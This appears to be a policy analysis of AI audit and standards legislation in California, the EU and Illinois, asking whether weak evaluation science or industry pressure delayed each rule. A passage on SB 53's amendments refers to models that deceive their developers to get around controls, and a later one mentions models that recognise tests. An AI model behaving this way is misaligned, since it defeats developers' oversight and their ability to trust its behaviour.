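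After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its task included a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. It endorsed no bill but recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, and it found that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown since its March draft.

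The experts Newsom asked for an analysis did not produce a test that could decide whether a model was safe to release, and the release ban never came back. They delivered the analysis in under nine months, and he signed a bill about three months later, so the timing alone suggests a delay that ended when the evidence arrived. But Wiener may simply have learned from the veto what the governor would sign. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) reports that he tailored SB 53 to win Newsom's support.

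### The audit clause in SB 53

In July 2025, a committee amended SB 53 to require yearly audits of large developers starting in 2030. The audits would have been undemanding, because the auditor would only have checked whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol. The results would have gone to the Attorney General.

The 2030 date for audits is the best evidence in the California record that a measurement gap can lead legislators to postpone regulation. The committee wanted the audits, following the expert group's advice on third-party assessment, but delayed them because there were too few auditors. It may also have chosen a distant date to placate opponents, but legislators who favour a rule have little reason to invent a shortage.

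By 11 September, the bill no longer contained the audit clause. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns" and listed 13 changes. The table shows the removal of the audit clause and six of the other changes.

| Provision | Earlier version | September version | Did the earlier version need a missing test or assessor? |
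|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None | Yes, auditors |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Covers contractors | Leaves contractors out | No |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney General makes regulations | Department of Technology advises the legislature | No |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million | No |
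| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Developer publishes them | Developer sends the state confidential summaries | No |
| Theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) | Reportable in itself | Reportable if it causes death or injury | No |

One change widened the bill by lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as a catastrophe from more than 100 to more than 50. But most of the changes favoured developers, and weak evaluation science cannot explain them, because collecting a $10 million fine or protecting a contractor who reports a danger does not require better benchmarks. The Attorney General's lost power is a partial exception, since keeping the definition current takes technical judgment. However, the Department of Technology still has to make that judgment every year, even though it cannot act on it.

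The timing also counts against the measurement explanation. The 2030 start date had already addressed the objection that there were too few auditors, and legislators probably learned little between July and September about how many there would be five years later. The shortage explains the deferral, but opposition better explains the deletion. Deleting the clause lost little in one respect, because a later legislature could restore it before 2030. But a date in the statute would have given prospective auditors reason to expect customers.

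Two less visible changes also suggest that distrust of the tests was not why legislators cut the bill. In early July, the bill would have made developers describe how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments and how much access they had given outside testers before release. In September, they had to describe only how they used third parties and how far they had involved outside evaluators. Legislators who distrusted the tests would have had good reason to keep the fuller disclosures, which would have exposed bad tests and required no auditor. The other change concerned models that deceive their developers to get around controls. In July, such deception was always a reportable incident unless it occurred in a test designed to provoke it. By September, it counted only if it demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", and judging that takes more evaluation science than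 applying the July wording.

Of the columns for the invented bill, SB 53 looks most like the one in which industry pressure decides, since it drops the audit and keeps a reduced version of the publication duties. The mixed account, in which developers get their way only where the missing science gives undecided legislators a reason to agree, does not fit the smaller penalty or the loss of protection for contractors. It may still explain why the audit was removed completely while the fine and the whistleblower clause were only reduced, because the shortage of auditors could have made the audit the easiest requirement to give up. But the audit may also have been one of the most burdensome duties for developers, and the committee's list does not show which consideration mattered more.

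Industry was divided over SB 53. Anthropic supported it, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and other trade associations offered to drop their opposition in return for amendments. The bill also lacked the two clauses that would have best helped distinguish between the explanations. It offered developers no immunity for passing a test, and Senator Scott Wiener's office emphasized that it created no new liability for harm.

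### The same clause in other bills

SB 53 was one case among several. *SB 813* (July 2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reviews the recent bills that had contained an AI audit requirement. None had become law with the requirement intact.

| Bill | Subject | Proposed audit | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier models | Yearly check against the developer's own protocol | Clause dropped out; bill became law |
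| SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Regular compliance audits | Clause dropped out; bill became law |
| SB 503 | Bias in health-care AI | Compliance audit of developers' systems | Clause dropped out; bill awaited an Assembly vote |
| AB 1064 | Companion chatbots for children | Regular audits, with all the documents the auditor needs | Newsom vetoed the bill |
| AB 1018 | Automated decisions with serious consequences for people | Compliance audit of developers | Clause still in; bill awaited a Senate vote |
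| AB 2023 and SB 1119 | Companion chatbots | Yearly audit, under professional standards set by the Attorney General | Clause still in; both bills pending |

These bills dealt with very different dangers. A perfect test of whether a model helps with biological weapons would not show whether a chatbot company follows its suicide protocol, or whether a hospital's software disadvantages some patients. So the weakness of any single test does not explain the whole pattern well. But all the bills needed independent professional auditors whom companies, courts and the state would accept, and no such profession existed. All of them would also impose costs on the companies concerned.

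The committee favoured the first of these explanations. It quoted a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations, TechNet, TechCA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complicated audits. The committee took the letter to suggest that the "primary obstacle" to requiring audits was the absence of a framework, rather than a lack of interest. Such a framework would settle who may audit, what standards they apply and who holds them to account.

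### Were the missing auditors the obstacle?

The business groups were largely right on the facts. METR is short of capacity, and its work can be very expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office, puts the computing used in a single METR investigation of an OpenAI incident at about $400,000. OpenAI supplied the computing for free, which helps with METR's resources but not its independence. The California Board of Accountancy, which has no AI products to protect, also expected inconsistency in who would perform audits and how.

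The committee's statement about auditors could be true and still be a poor explanation of how legislators voted. The committee based its "primary obstacle" on the stated reasons of groups opposing a bill. It was also not neutral, because its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had written AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors that would help to supply the missing framework.

AB 1405, the bill the business groups were writing against, was an early attempt to build the framework they wanted in place before audits were required. The 2025 version would have required auditors conducting audits mandated by other statutes to enrol with the state, describe their methods, keep records for ten years and avoid conflicts of interest. It did not itself require anyone to undergo an audit. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), a coalition that included the Chamber and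 TechCA nevertheless called the bill premature and objected that it imposed a mandatory auditing regime before standards and qualified auditors existed.

Critics did have a case against this particular bill, because it required little proof of competence. Applicants to the registry had to list any relevant certifications but did not need to have one. A state list that included weak auditors might give them credibility they had not earned. That is a clearer reason to make the registry stricter than to do without one.

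The legislature's next steps are better evidence than the letter. The agency that would run the registry expected it to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, and the registry bill, AB 1405, stalled in committee on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. SB 53 lost its audit clause at about the same time. SB 813, Senator Jerry McNerney's bill on organisations that verify AI systems, had stalled in May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). In one session, legislators dropped the audit requirement and shelved both bills meant to supply auditors. If the shortage of auditors had been their main worry, they should have wanted to pass at least one of those bills. Cost may explain why they passed neither, since both stalled in the committees that weigh spending.

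In August 2025, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed the registry. Its letter, *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), argued that AI auditing was "immature" and might not be ready by 2027. A year later the association also opposed SB 813, even though amendments of 24 August 2026 had removed a planned state commission and the state standards that it would have written. The association's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) welcomed both removals but called the rest of the bill premature, partly because California had no general requirement for private companies to have their AI audited. A legislator who accepted both letters' arguments could not require audits until there were competent auditors, or set up a scheme to recognise competent auditors until audits were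 required.

The 2026 letter also said that the bill gave no meaningful criteria for judging an applicant's benchmarks and methods. The deleted commission was meant to write standards for such assessments.

The association consistently held that standards should come from international bodies and that companies should rely on risk management programmes and impact assessments, which they carry out themselves. That is a reasonable position, and nothing here shows that the association was insincere. But because it preferred these tools to audits, a larger supply of auditors probably would not have won its support, and the record suggests that better measurement would not have either.

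The shortage led supporters of audits to defer them and gave opponents a respectable and true argument, which may well have persuaded some undecided legislators. But the committee's inference goes too far, because the evidence does not show that the shortage was the primary obstacle. Illinois, which had much the same auditors available, made yearly audits of large frontier developers compulsory in July 2026.

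### What California signed in 2026

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires an audit. The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that nothing in it obliges a company to undergo one as a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in California. However, the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* gives the impression that companies must now have their AI audited, and StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements". *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, more accurately describes a "voluntary flexible framework".

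The two laws regulate auditors. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an independent verification organisation. Applicants must set out their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Auditors may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the fee must not depend on the result. AB 1405, in the version at CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, two years later than the 2025 draft proposed. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits covered by the law. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors from the registry.

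This supplies part of the framework that the business groups had found missing, with rules on who may audit and what happens to those who do it badly. It provides much less guidance on what an auditor should measure. In July, SB 813 would still have created a commission to write two sets of standards, a minimum for complying with state law and an advanced set for systems that went well beyond that minimum. The advanced standards had to address whether a system's risk was appropriate to its purpose and its foreseeable misuse. The August amendments instead require the agency to consider existing standards and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

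Weak evaluation science explains what happened to SB 813 better than it explains what happened to SB 53. SB 813 lost the part that most needed good evaluation science but kept the registration of auditors, which needs little. The California Chamber of Commerce had also objected on grounds of expertise, arguing that seven commissioners could not know enough to judge AI in every field, including medicine, finance and transport, while established standards bodies draw on thousands of specialists. But TechNet had attacked the bill's standards for adding to a patchwork of state rules, so better science would not have removed all the resistance. The August amendments also stated explicitly that audits were voluntary, which has nothing to do with how hard standards are to write.

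The definition of an audit also changed. In July, it was an assessment of an AI system or model against one of the new standards. In the final law, it is an assessment of the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor can assess those without a valid test of what the model might do. Accountants may do much of this work, because AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its requirements.

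SB 813 also contains a much weaker version of the immunity clause in the invented bill. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit of the system under a standard identified through the law is relevant to the case but does not decide it. The legislature kept this provision, although a legislature worried above all about unreliable tests might have postponed it until the standards were settled. But the provision is so mild that it probably adds little to what a judge would allow anyway.

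The Business Software Alliance feared that this provision would pressure companies to buy audits as a defence against lawsuits, and asked for a statement that skipping an audit could not by itself establish fault. The final text has no such statement. The pressure may help auditors, who need clients to gain experience. California has given companies little other reason to hire them.

California's registry is due one year before the audits in the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have begun. If a shortage of recognised auditors kept those audits out of the law, legislators should by 2029 be much more willing to restore them.

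## How missing technical standards postponed the EU's high-risk AI rules

California's legislators dropped their audit requirement before it became law, whereas the EU postponed its demanding rules for high-risk AI after enacting them. In the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators justified the postponement by citing a compliance burden "heavier than expected", which they attributed to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

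This is among the plainest official statements that a measurement gap delayed an AI law. But the delay supports the claim about weak science only if the standards were late because nobody knew how to measure something, rather than because a committee was slow.

The postponed rules cover "high-risk" systems, most of which are not frontier models. These systems are either for sensitive uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, or part of products already covered by EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The scientific difficulty is therefore mostly in measuring accuracy, bias and robustness in a particular use, and has little to do with biological weapons or loss of control.

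### From a general duty to a cited standard

The AI Act tells providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. It gives no figures. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains how the detail is supposed to arrive:

1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. For the AI Act it asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, dataset quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
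2. Experts in a joint committee called JTC 21 write the drafts. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft.
3. The national standards organisations put each draft out for public comment, and normally hold a formal vote afterwards.
4. The Commission checks the published standard against the Act. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that matches each legal requirement to a clause.
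5. Authorities must then presume that a system which follows the cited standard meets the requirements it covers. An authority that disagrees has to prove its case.

The last step, called the presumption of conformity, makes a harmonised standard worth waiting for. Following a standard is voluntary, and a provider may show compliance another way.

### A duty in force without its standard

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and the accuracy duty takes effect before a standard exists. The company must still comply, so it chooses its own metrics, decides how large a difference in error rates between men and women it can defend, and documents these choices. An authority may reject its argument two years later. The authority would also have difficulty, because it would have to persuade a court that the software's level of accuracy was inappropriate when nobody has agreed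 what level is appropriate. Authorities in two countries could also judge the same software differently.

So the company must meet the duty, but neither side can say with confidence what would satisfy it. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". "Efficient" seems the right word, because companies can comply without the standards, but more slowly, at greater expense and with less certainty.

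For some manufacturers, missing standards can also remove the option of assessing their own products. Certain product laws let a manufacturer do this if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amended AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also applied either standards covering all the AI requirements or "common specifications", which are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor. Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, describes the same problem under the EU's radio equipment law, where nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessments until the EU harmonised the relevant cybersecurity standards in 2025.

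### JTC 21's timetable

CEN and CENELEC set up their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021. The committee's secretariat described the schedule in slides for national officials, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Later dates in the table come from the standards bodies, the amending regulation and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

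| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests the standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| July 2024 | EU publishes the AI Act |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Commission makes a new request, with a deadline of August 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC shorten their procedure and aim for the last quarter of 2026 |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
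| 20 January 2026 | EU data protection authorities deliver a joint opinion on the proposal |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the first of the standards, EN 18286 |
| 27 July 2026 | The postponement takes effect |
| 14 October 2026 | Commission's citation of EN 18286 appears in the Official Journal |

The second deadline fell in the month the first high-risk duties were due to start. Even if JTC 21 had met it, the Commission would have had no time to check the standards and companies no time to apply them.

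EN 18286 is a quality management standard. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it gives organisations a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. It helps a provider comply with one article of the Act. A provider of hiring software could follow the standard fully and still not know how accurate the software has to be.

The other main standards were unfinished in the summer. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government, listed the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and conformity assessment as still under development in July 2026. (JTC 21 had by then published a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.)

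### Why the standards were late

Unsettled science is part of the reason the standards were late. Smith writes that the EU asked for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art", and the JTC 21 secretariat called them the first of their kind. The order of completion also fits this explanation, since the quality management standard, which needs little measurement, was finished first and the bias standard, which needs a great deal, came later.

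But the draft standard on logging was late too. A logging standard has to settle which events a system should record and how. That may cause plenty of argument, but it is hardly an unsolved measurement problem. The same is largely true of a standard for telling users how a system works. If science were the main obstacle, these parts should have been ready well before the standard on bias. Portail Qualité lists logging, transparency and human oversight as parts of a single "AI trustworthiness framework", so work on one part may have held up the others.

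European standard-setting is generally slow. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four. JTC 21 originally had 23 months and took about 38 to produce its first requested standard, which was late but still faster than the six-year average. The comparison is rough because the average may count from a different starting point, but it suggests that the original deadline was unrealistic regardless of the state of AI science.

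Technical standards have also been delayed in other fields. Smith mentions medical devices, machinery, and a cement standard whose revision has taken more than a decade, and adds that AI is presumably harder to standardise than cement. The EU was also years late with its criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals. The first standard for its Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, appeared only on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

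The timing of the request made the work harder. The Commission sent it 14 months before the EU published the Act, so for over a year the experts were drafting standards for a law that legislators could still change. *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper from the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, says the work could begin in earnest only after the EU adopted the Act. That would have left about nine months before the April 2025 deadline.

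The drafting committee, JTC 21, was another source of delay. More than 300 experts from 24 countries took part in its May 2025 meeting, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025), and over 1,000 more worked in national committees. The secretariat told national officials that many of the experts had never drafted a standard and that reaching consensus took time. JTC 21 also turned down joint development of two key standards with the international bodies ISO and IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024). That decision had some justification, because the existing ISO/IEC standard on AI management has goals and definitions that don't match the Act's, as the Commission's FAQ explains. Better evaluation research would not have solved this legal mismatch.

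CEN and CENELEC's remedies suggest that they blamed the delay on drafting and procedure. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they asked for a small group of experienced experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and agreed to skip the formal vote on any standard that did well in public consultation. Neither step helps anyone measure bias. Under the faster procedure, consultation comments are held over until the next version of the standard. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. A standard finished this way may be published on time with scientific disagreements unresolved, so its publication will not prove that the science has matured.

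ANEC (2025), which represents consumers in standard-setting and takes part in the AI work, reported technical complexity, an inefficient management system, and "obfuscation" about what the standards should contain and how to draft them. If the obfuscation came from companies that wanted the rules delayed, the missing standards would partly result from industry pressure and could not count as a separate cause of the postponement. However, ANEC names nobody, and many companies have good reason to want standards, because the presumption of conformity protects them. Outsiders cannot easily check who was responsible. In November 2026 the EU's ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

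Unsettled science probably delayed the standards on bias and accuracy. But most of the overall delay seems to have come from an impossible timetable and a large, inexperienced committee, and would likely have happened even with good tests.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. At JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen that week, the Commission stressed how urgently it needed the "long-overdue standards", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

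ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported that the proposal tied the start of the duties to the availability of help with compliance, including harmonised standards. The Annex III duties would start six months after the Commission decided that adequate standards, common specifications or guidance existed, and the Annex I duties twelve months after. If the Commission made no such decision, the duties would start anyway, in December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. If the Commission had decided on 31 December 2026 that the help was adequate, the hiring software would have had to comply by the end of June 2027, about five months before the final date.

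This is almost exactly the rule that a legislature would write if missing standards were its only concern. Parliament and the Council, in which ministers from the member states sit, did not keep it. The amended Act has fixed dates:

- Annex III duties start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than the original date.
- Annex I duties start on 2 August 2028, 12 months later than the original date.

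These are the proposal's final dates, without the possibility of an earlier start. The recitals give no explicit reason for this change, but they refer to legal certainty and avoiding further delays, and direct the Commission to have its support measures ready in time.

Critics of the proposal objected to its uncertain timing. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* pointed out that businesses would face "a moving target" because they could not know when the Commission would start the countdown to the rules taking effect. DIGITALEUROPE called the link to standards "conceptually sound" but objected that key dates would depend on the Commission's judgment. It said companies typically need at least 12 months after the EU cites a standard, and asked for December 2027 and August 2028 as the default dates. Legislators probably reasoned similarly, although the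 match between DIGITALEUROPE's request and the law doesn't establish that one caused the other.

With fixed dates, the public loses the chance of an earlier start, and companies lose any assurance that the standards will be ready before the rules apply. CEN and CENELEC aim to finish the remaining standards in late 2026. If they do, and the Commission takes three months to cite them, as it did with EN 18286, the 12 months that DIGITALEUROPE says companies need would end in about spring 2028. The Annex III duties start in December 2027, which is too early by that measure, so a second request for postponement would not be surprising. Legislators' response to it, especially if the standards are available by then, would be better evidence of their motives than the recitals.

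The postponement also weakens the rules permanently for some systems. The Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties start, unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The recitals extend the exemption to later units of the same type and model. A company now has 16 more months to launch hiring software that may never have to meet the requirements.

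### Competitiveness and industry pressure

Besides late standards, the recitals mention late guidance, common specifications and national authorities. Member states were supposed to designate their authorities by August 2025, but DIGITALEUROPE reported six months later that only a limited number had finished. Advances in evaluation science would not have sped up those appointments. The Commission was responsible for the guidance and common specifications, so it was asking for more time partly because its own work was late.

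The Commission presented the package as a way to cut burdens on business and save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, noted the talk of "simplification" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness" when Parliament adopted the law in June 2026. Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and was disappointed by the changes, calling them "more cosmetic than real" and concluding that the EU had mainly gained time. If competitiveness had been the main motive, a lasting cut in the duties would have served it better than a delay.

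DIGITALEUROPE would have agreed with much of this. It argued that the rules should be paused because companies could not realistically comply without standards, guidance and working authorities. But it wanted the delay passed quickly in a separate law, so that legislators could take their time over deeper changes. Parliament and the Council passed everything in one law instead. The table compares the association's February 2026 requests with the result.

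| DIGITALEUROPE's request | What the law contains | Did the request rest on missing standards or guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| Default start dates of December 2027 and August 2028 | Both, as fixed dates | Yes |
| 12 months' grace on transparency duties, for providers and for organisations that use AI | Four months, only for marking AI-generated content, and only for providers of existing systems | Yes |
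| Apply AI rules to all regulated products through their own sector's laws | Machinery moved; most other products stay under the Act | Partly |
| End the registration requirements | Simpler registration | No |
| Replace the fixed list of safeguards for using sensitive data to detect bias | List kept | No |
| Put the exemption for later units of existing models into the binding articles | Explanation stays in a recital | No |

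DIGITALEUROPE fully obtained only the delay, the request that missing standards best justified. That fits the mixed account, in which industry pressure works only where there is a real gap. The transparency request fits less well, because it rested on the same kind of argument but legislators gave existing systems four months instead of the six the Commission had proposed. One association's list is a small sample, and the delay may be worth more to companies than all the other requests together. The Commission had also proposed the delay before DIGITALEUROPE wrote this paper, though the association had been leading calls for simplification since early 2025.

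Some changes had nothing to do with standards. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. Legislators justified this partly by the burden on smaller firms. But the same law gave the EU's AI Office detailed powers to inspect and fine, which a legislature simply giving in to industry would probably not have done.

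ANEC opposed the postponement altogether. It argued that harmonised standards are voluntary and cannot be a precondition for legal duties, that companies are used to working while standards change, and that a delay would show that slow technical work can stall the EU's ambitions. The first point is legally correct, except where a manufacturer loses the right to assess its own product. The second is persuasive for a large medical device company with a compliance department, but less so for a start-up selling its first hiring tool, because such a firm is the least able to devise its own method of proving accuracy and defend it to an authority.

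### Duties that started without standards

The high-risk duties can be compared with other parts of the Act, which the same legislature passed. The amendment that postponed those duties also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent (often called "nudification" apps) and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, about four months after the amendment took effect.

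The ban has two parts for companies that supply AI. The first makes it illegal to sell a system intended to make such material, and applying that rule requires no test of the system's performance. The second bans a general image generator if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent them. Legislators did not specify what failure rate counts as reliable. They explained in a recital that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. This description is about as vague as the Act's accuracy requirement, but legislators did not wait for a standard.

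There is a good technical reason for the difference. An investigator can show that a generator's failure is reproducible by getting it to produce a banned image several times, but nobody can show that hiring software is inaccurate from a few bad decisions. The obvious political reason is that few companies would publicly defend nudification apps. Both explanations predict that the ban would survive, so its survival isn't evidence for one over the other. But it does show that EU legislators will impose an open-ended technical duty without a standard when they consider the harm urgent.

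The duties on general-purpose models are a better test of whether weak evaluation science by itself led the EU to postpone rules. No harmonised standards existed for them, and the science is weaker here than for most high-risk systems because it has to deal with dangerous capabilities and models that recognise tests. If weak science were enough, the EU should have postponed these duties first. Instead, they have applied since August 2025, with extra duties for the models that pose the greatest risks, which the Act identifies partly by a compute threshold. The Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, and EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that it and national authorities began enforcement that day. Regulators can investigate an incident without an agreed benchmark, and by October they faced a first test over incidents at AI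 laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

A voluntary code of practice took the place of the standards. It gives no presumption of conformity, but providers may rely on it to show compliance once the Commission has assessed it as adequate. Much of it is management-based regulation, which Coglianese and Lazer recommend when results are hard to monitor. One commitment, which can be checked without measuring how dangerous a model is, requires a provider to say who inside the company oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is being done properly.

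Even this commitment needed explaining, and the European Commission published a legal analysis of it in October 2026, more than a year after the duties began. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the text through its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a checklist for providers. Lawyers can therefore supply some of the guidance that people expect from a standard, at least for duties about how a company organises itself. They would find it harder to derive an acceptable error rate for hiring software from the purpose of the Act.

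The Commission could probably have prepared a similar code for the process duties on high-risk systems, such as logging and risk management, and let those duties start on time while the accuracy requirements waited. Legislators postponed them all together. One argument for the delay is that the most capable general-purpose models come from a few large developers with their own evaluation teams, while high-risk systems come from many kinds of companies, many of them small. A small company can follow a published standard more easily than it can negotiate the meaning of a general duty with a regulator. This is a serious reason to wait for standards, but it has more to do with small firms' compliance costs than with what scientists can measure.

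## Legislatures that acted on the same evaluation science

Immature tests and a lack of auditors do not seem to be enough on their own to stop a rule, because legislatures with the same tests and auditors available have reached different decisions on similar rules. In September 2025 California's legislators removed from SB 53 a yearly check on whether large developers followed their own safety protocols. Eight months later the Illinois House passed almost the same check by 110 votes to none.

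### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent auditor every year. Both requirements start on 1 January 2028.

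The auditor checks compliance with the section of the law that contains these duties. That section requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor must check whether the developer kept its promises as well as whether the framework covers the ten required topics. The auditor's report covers whether the developer has "substantially complied", any material deviations, and the company's internal controls. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, may not make the fee depend on the result, and has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

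A developer's framework might promise to test each model for help with biological weapons before release and to have a named executive approve the results. The auditor asks for the test logs and the approval, and reports a deviation if the company released the model on 3 March but the executive signed on 5 March. If the test and approval came on time, the developer has complied, even if the test would have missed a dangerous model. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, describes the auditors as "examining model risks and mitigations", which goes further than the law's text.

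Illinois SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to written rules that the profession has maintained for decades. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, testimony for the technology trade association NetChoice, Bos (2026) objected that no such standards exist for frontier model safety. She said companies would face penalties of up to $3 million unless they found auditors, who did not yet exist, to carry out "undefined audits against non-existent standards".

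Her objection is right if the phrase means accepted standards for judging whether frontier models are safe, but much weaker if it means ordinary audit practice, such as staying independent, collecting enough evidence and documenting the work. An auditor can use those methods to compare dates on a log without any theory of AI risk. The law seems to require mostly ordinary audit practice, though assessing a developer's internal controls takes more judgment. Its test of competence is also loose, since it mentions only experience employing or contracting with people who know frontier safety. An accounting firm that had once hired a suitable consultant could argue that it qualified.

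A vague framework is a bigger problem for the auditor, who can't find a breach of a commitment that only says what a developer may do. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, supports the law but gives the example of a developer that writes "we may also solicit external expert input".

### Why the objection failed in Illinois

Illinois legislators knew about the shortage of auditors. Bos addressed her testimony to the House Executive Committee on 26 May 2026, and the committee approved the bill 12–0 that day, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Senate had already passed it 52–5, with sponsors from both parties. On 5 June the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Pritzker for a veto in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026). It called the audits premature and urged the state to study first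 whether credible auditors existed and what standards they would apply, but Pritzker signed the bill a month later.

Trade associations made similar arguments in California, where the committee handling the audit bills considered the lack of a framework for auditors the "primary obstacle". The same obstacle did not stop the Illinois bill.

The 2028 start date fell between requiring audits at once and waiting for a study. Bos wanted any audit duty to begin only after a study had found that auditors and standards existed or could exist. Under that condition, developers would benefit from every delay and nobody would have much reason to train as an auditor. A fixed date gives prospective auditors about 18 months' notice that they will have paying customers. Too few may be ready by then, and Illinois may face the same pressure for a second postponement as the EU. Illinois did not set up a way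 to certify auditors. California did, but its registry isn't due until 2029 and the state requires no audits.

Some of the delay was probably a general concession to developers, not a response to the shortage. The duty to publish a framework also takes effect in 2028, although large developers already have to publish one in California and do not need an auditor to do it. A framework has to be written before it can be audited, but the legislature could have started the publication duty in 2027, as it did with whistleblower protection.

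Bos also objected to a ban on deploying models that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", asking whether a 0.1% chance would be acceptable. Her question was a good one, and it raises the measurement problem in its hardest form. The enacted sections on definitions and on developers' safety duties contain no such ban.

### New York's lost clause

New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, has no audit requirement. According to the NYU Stern Center, the state "initially passed" one similar to Illinois's, but this was "quietly stripped" after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. The center favours stricter rules and does not report who asked for the removal or what reason they gave. Its account fits industry pressure better than concern about weak evaluation science, but it is thin evidence on its own.

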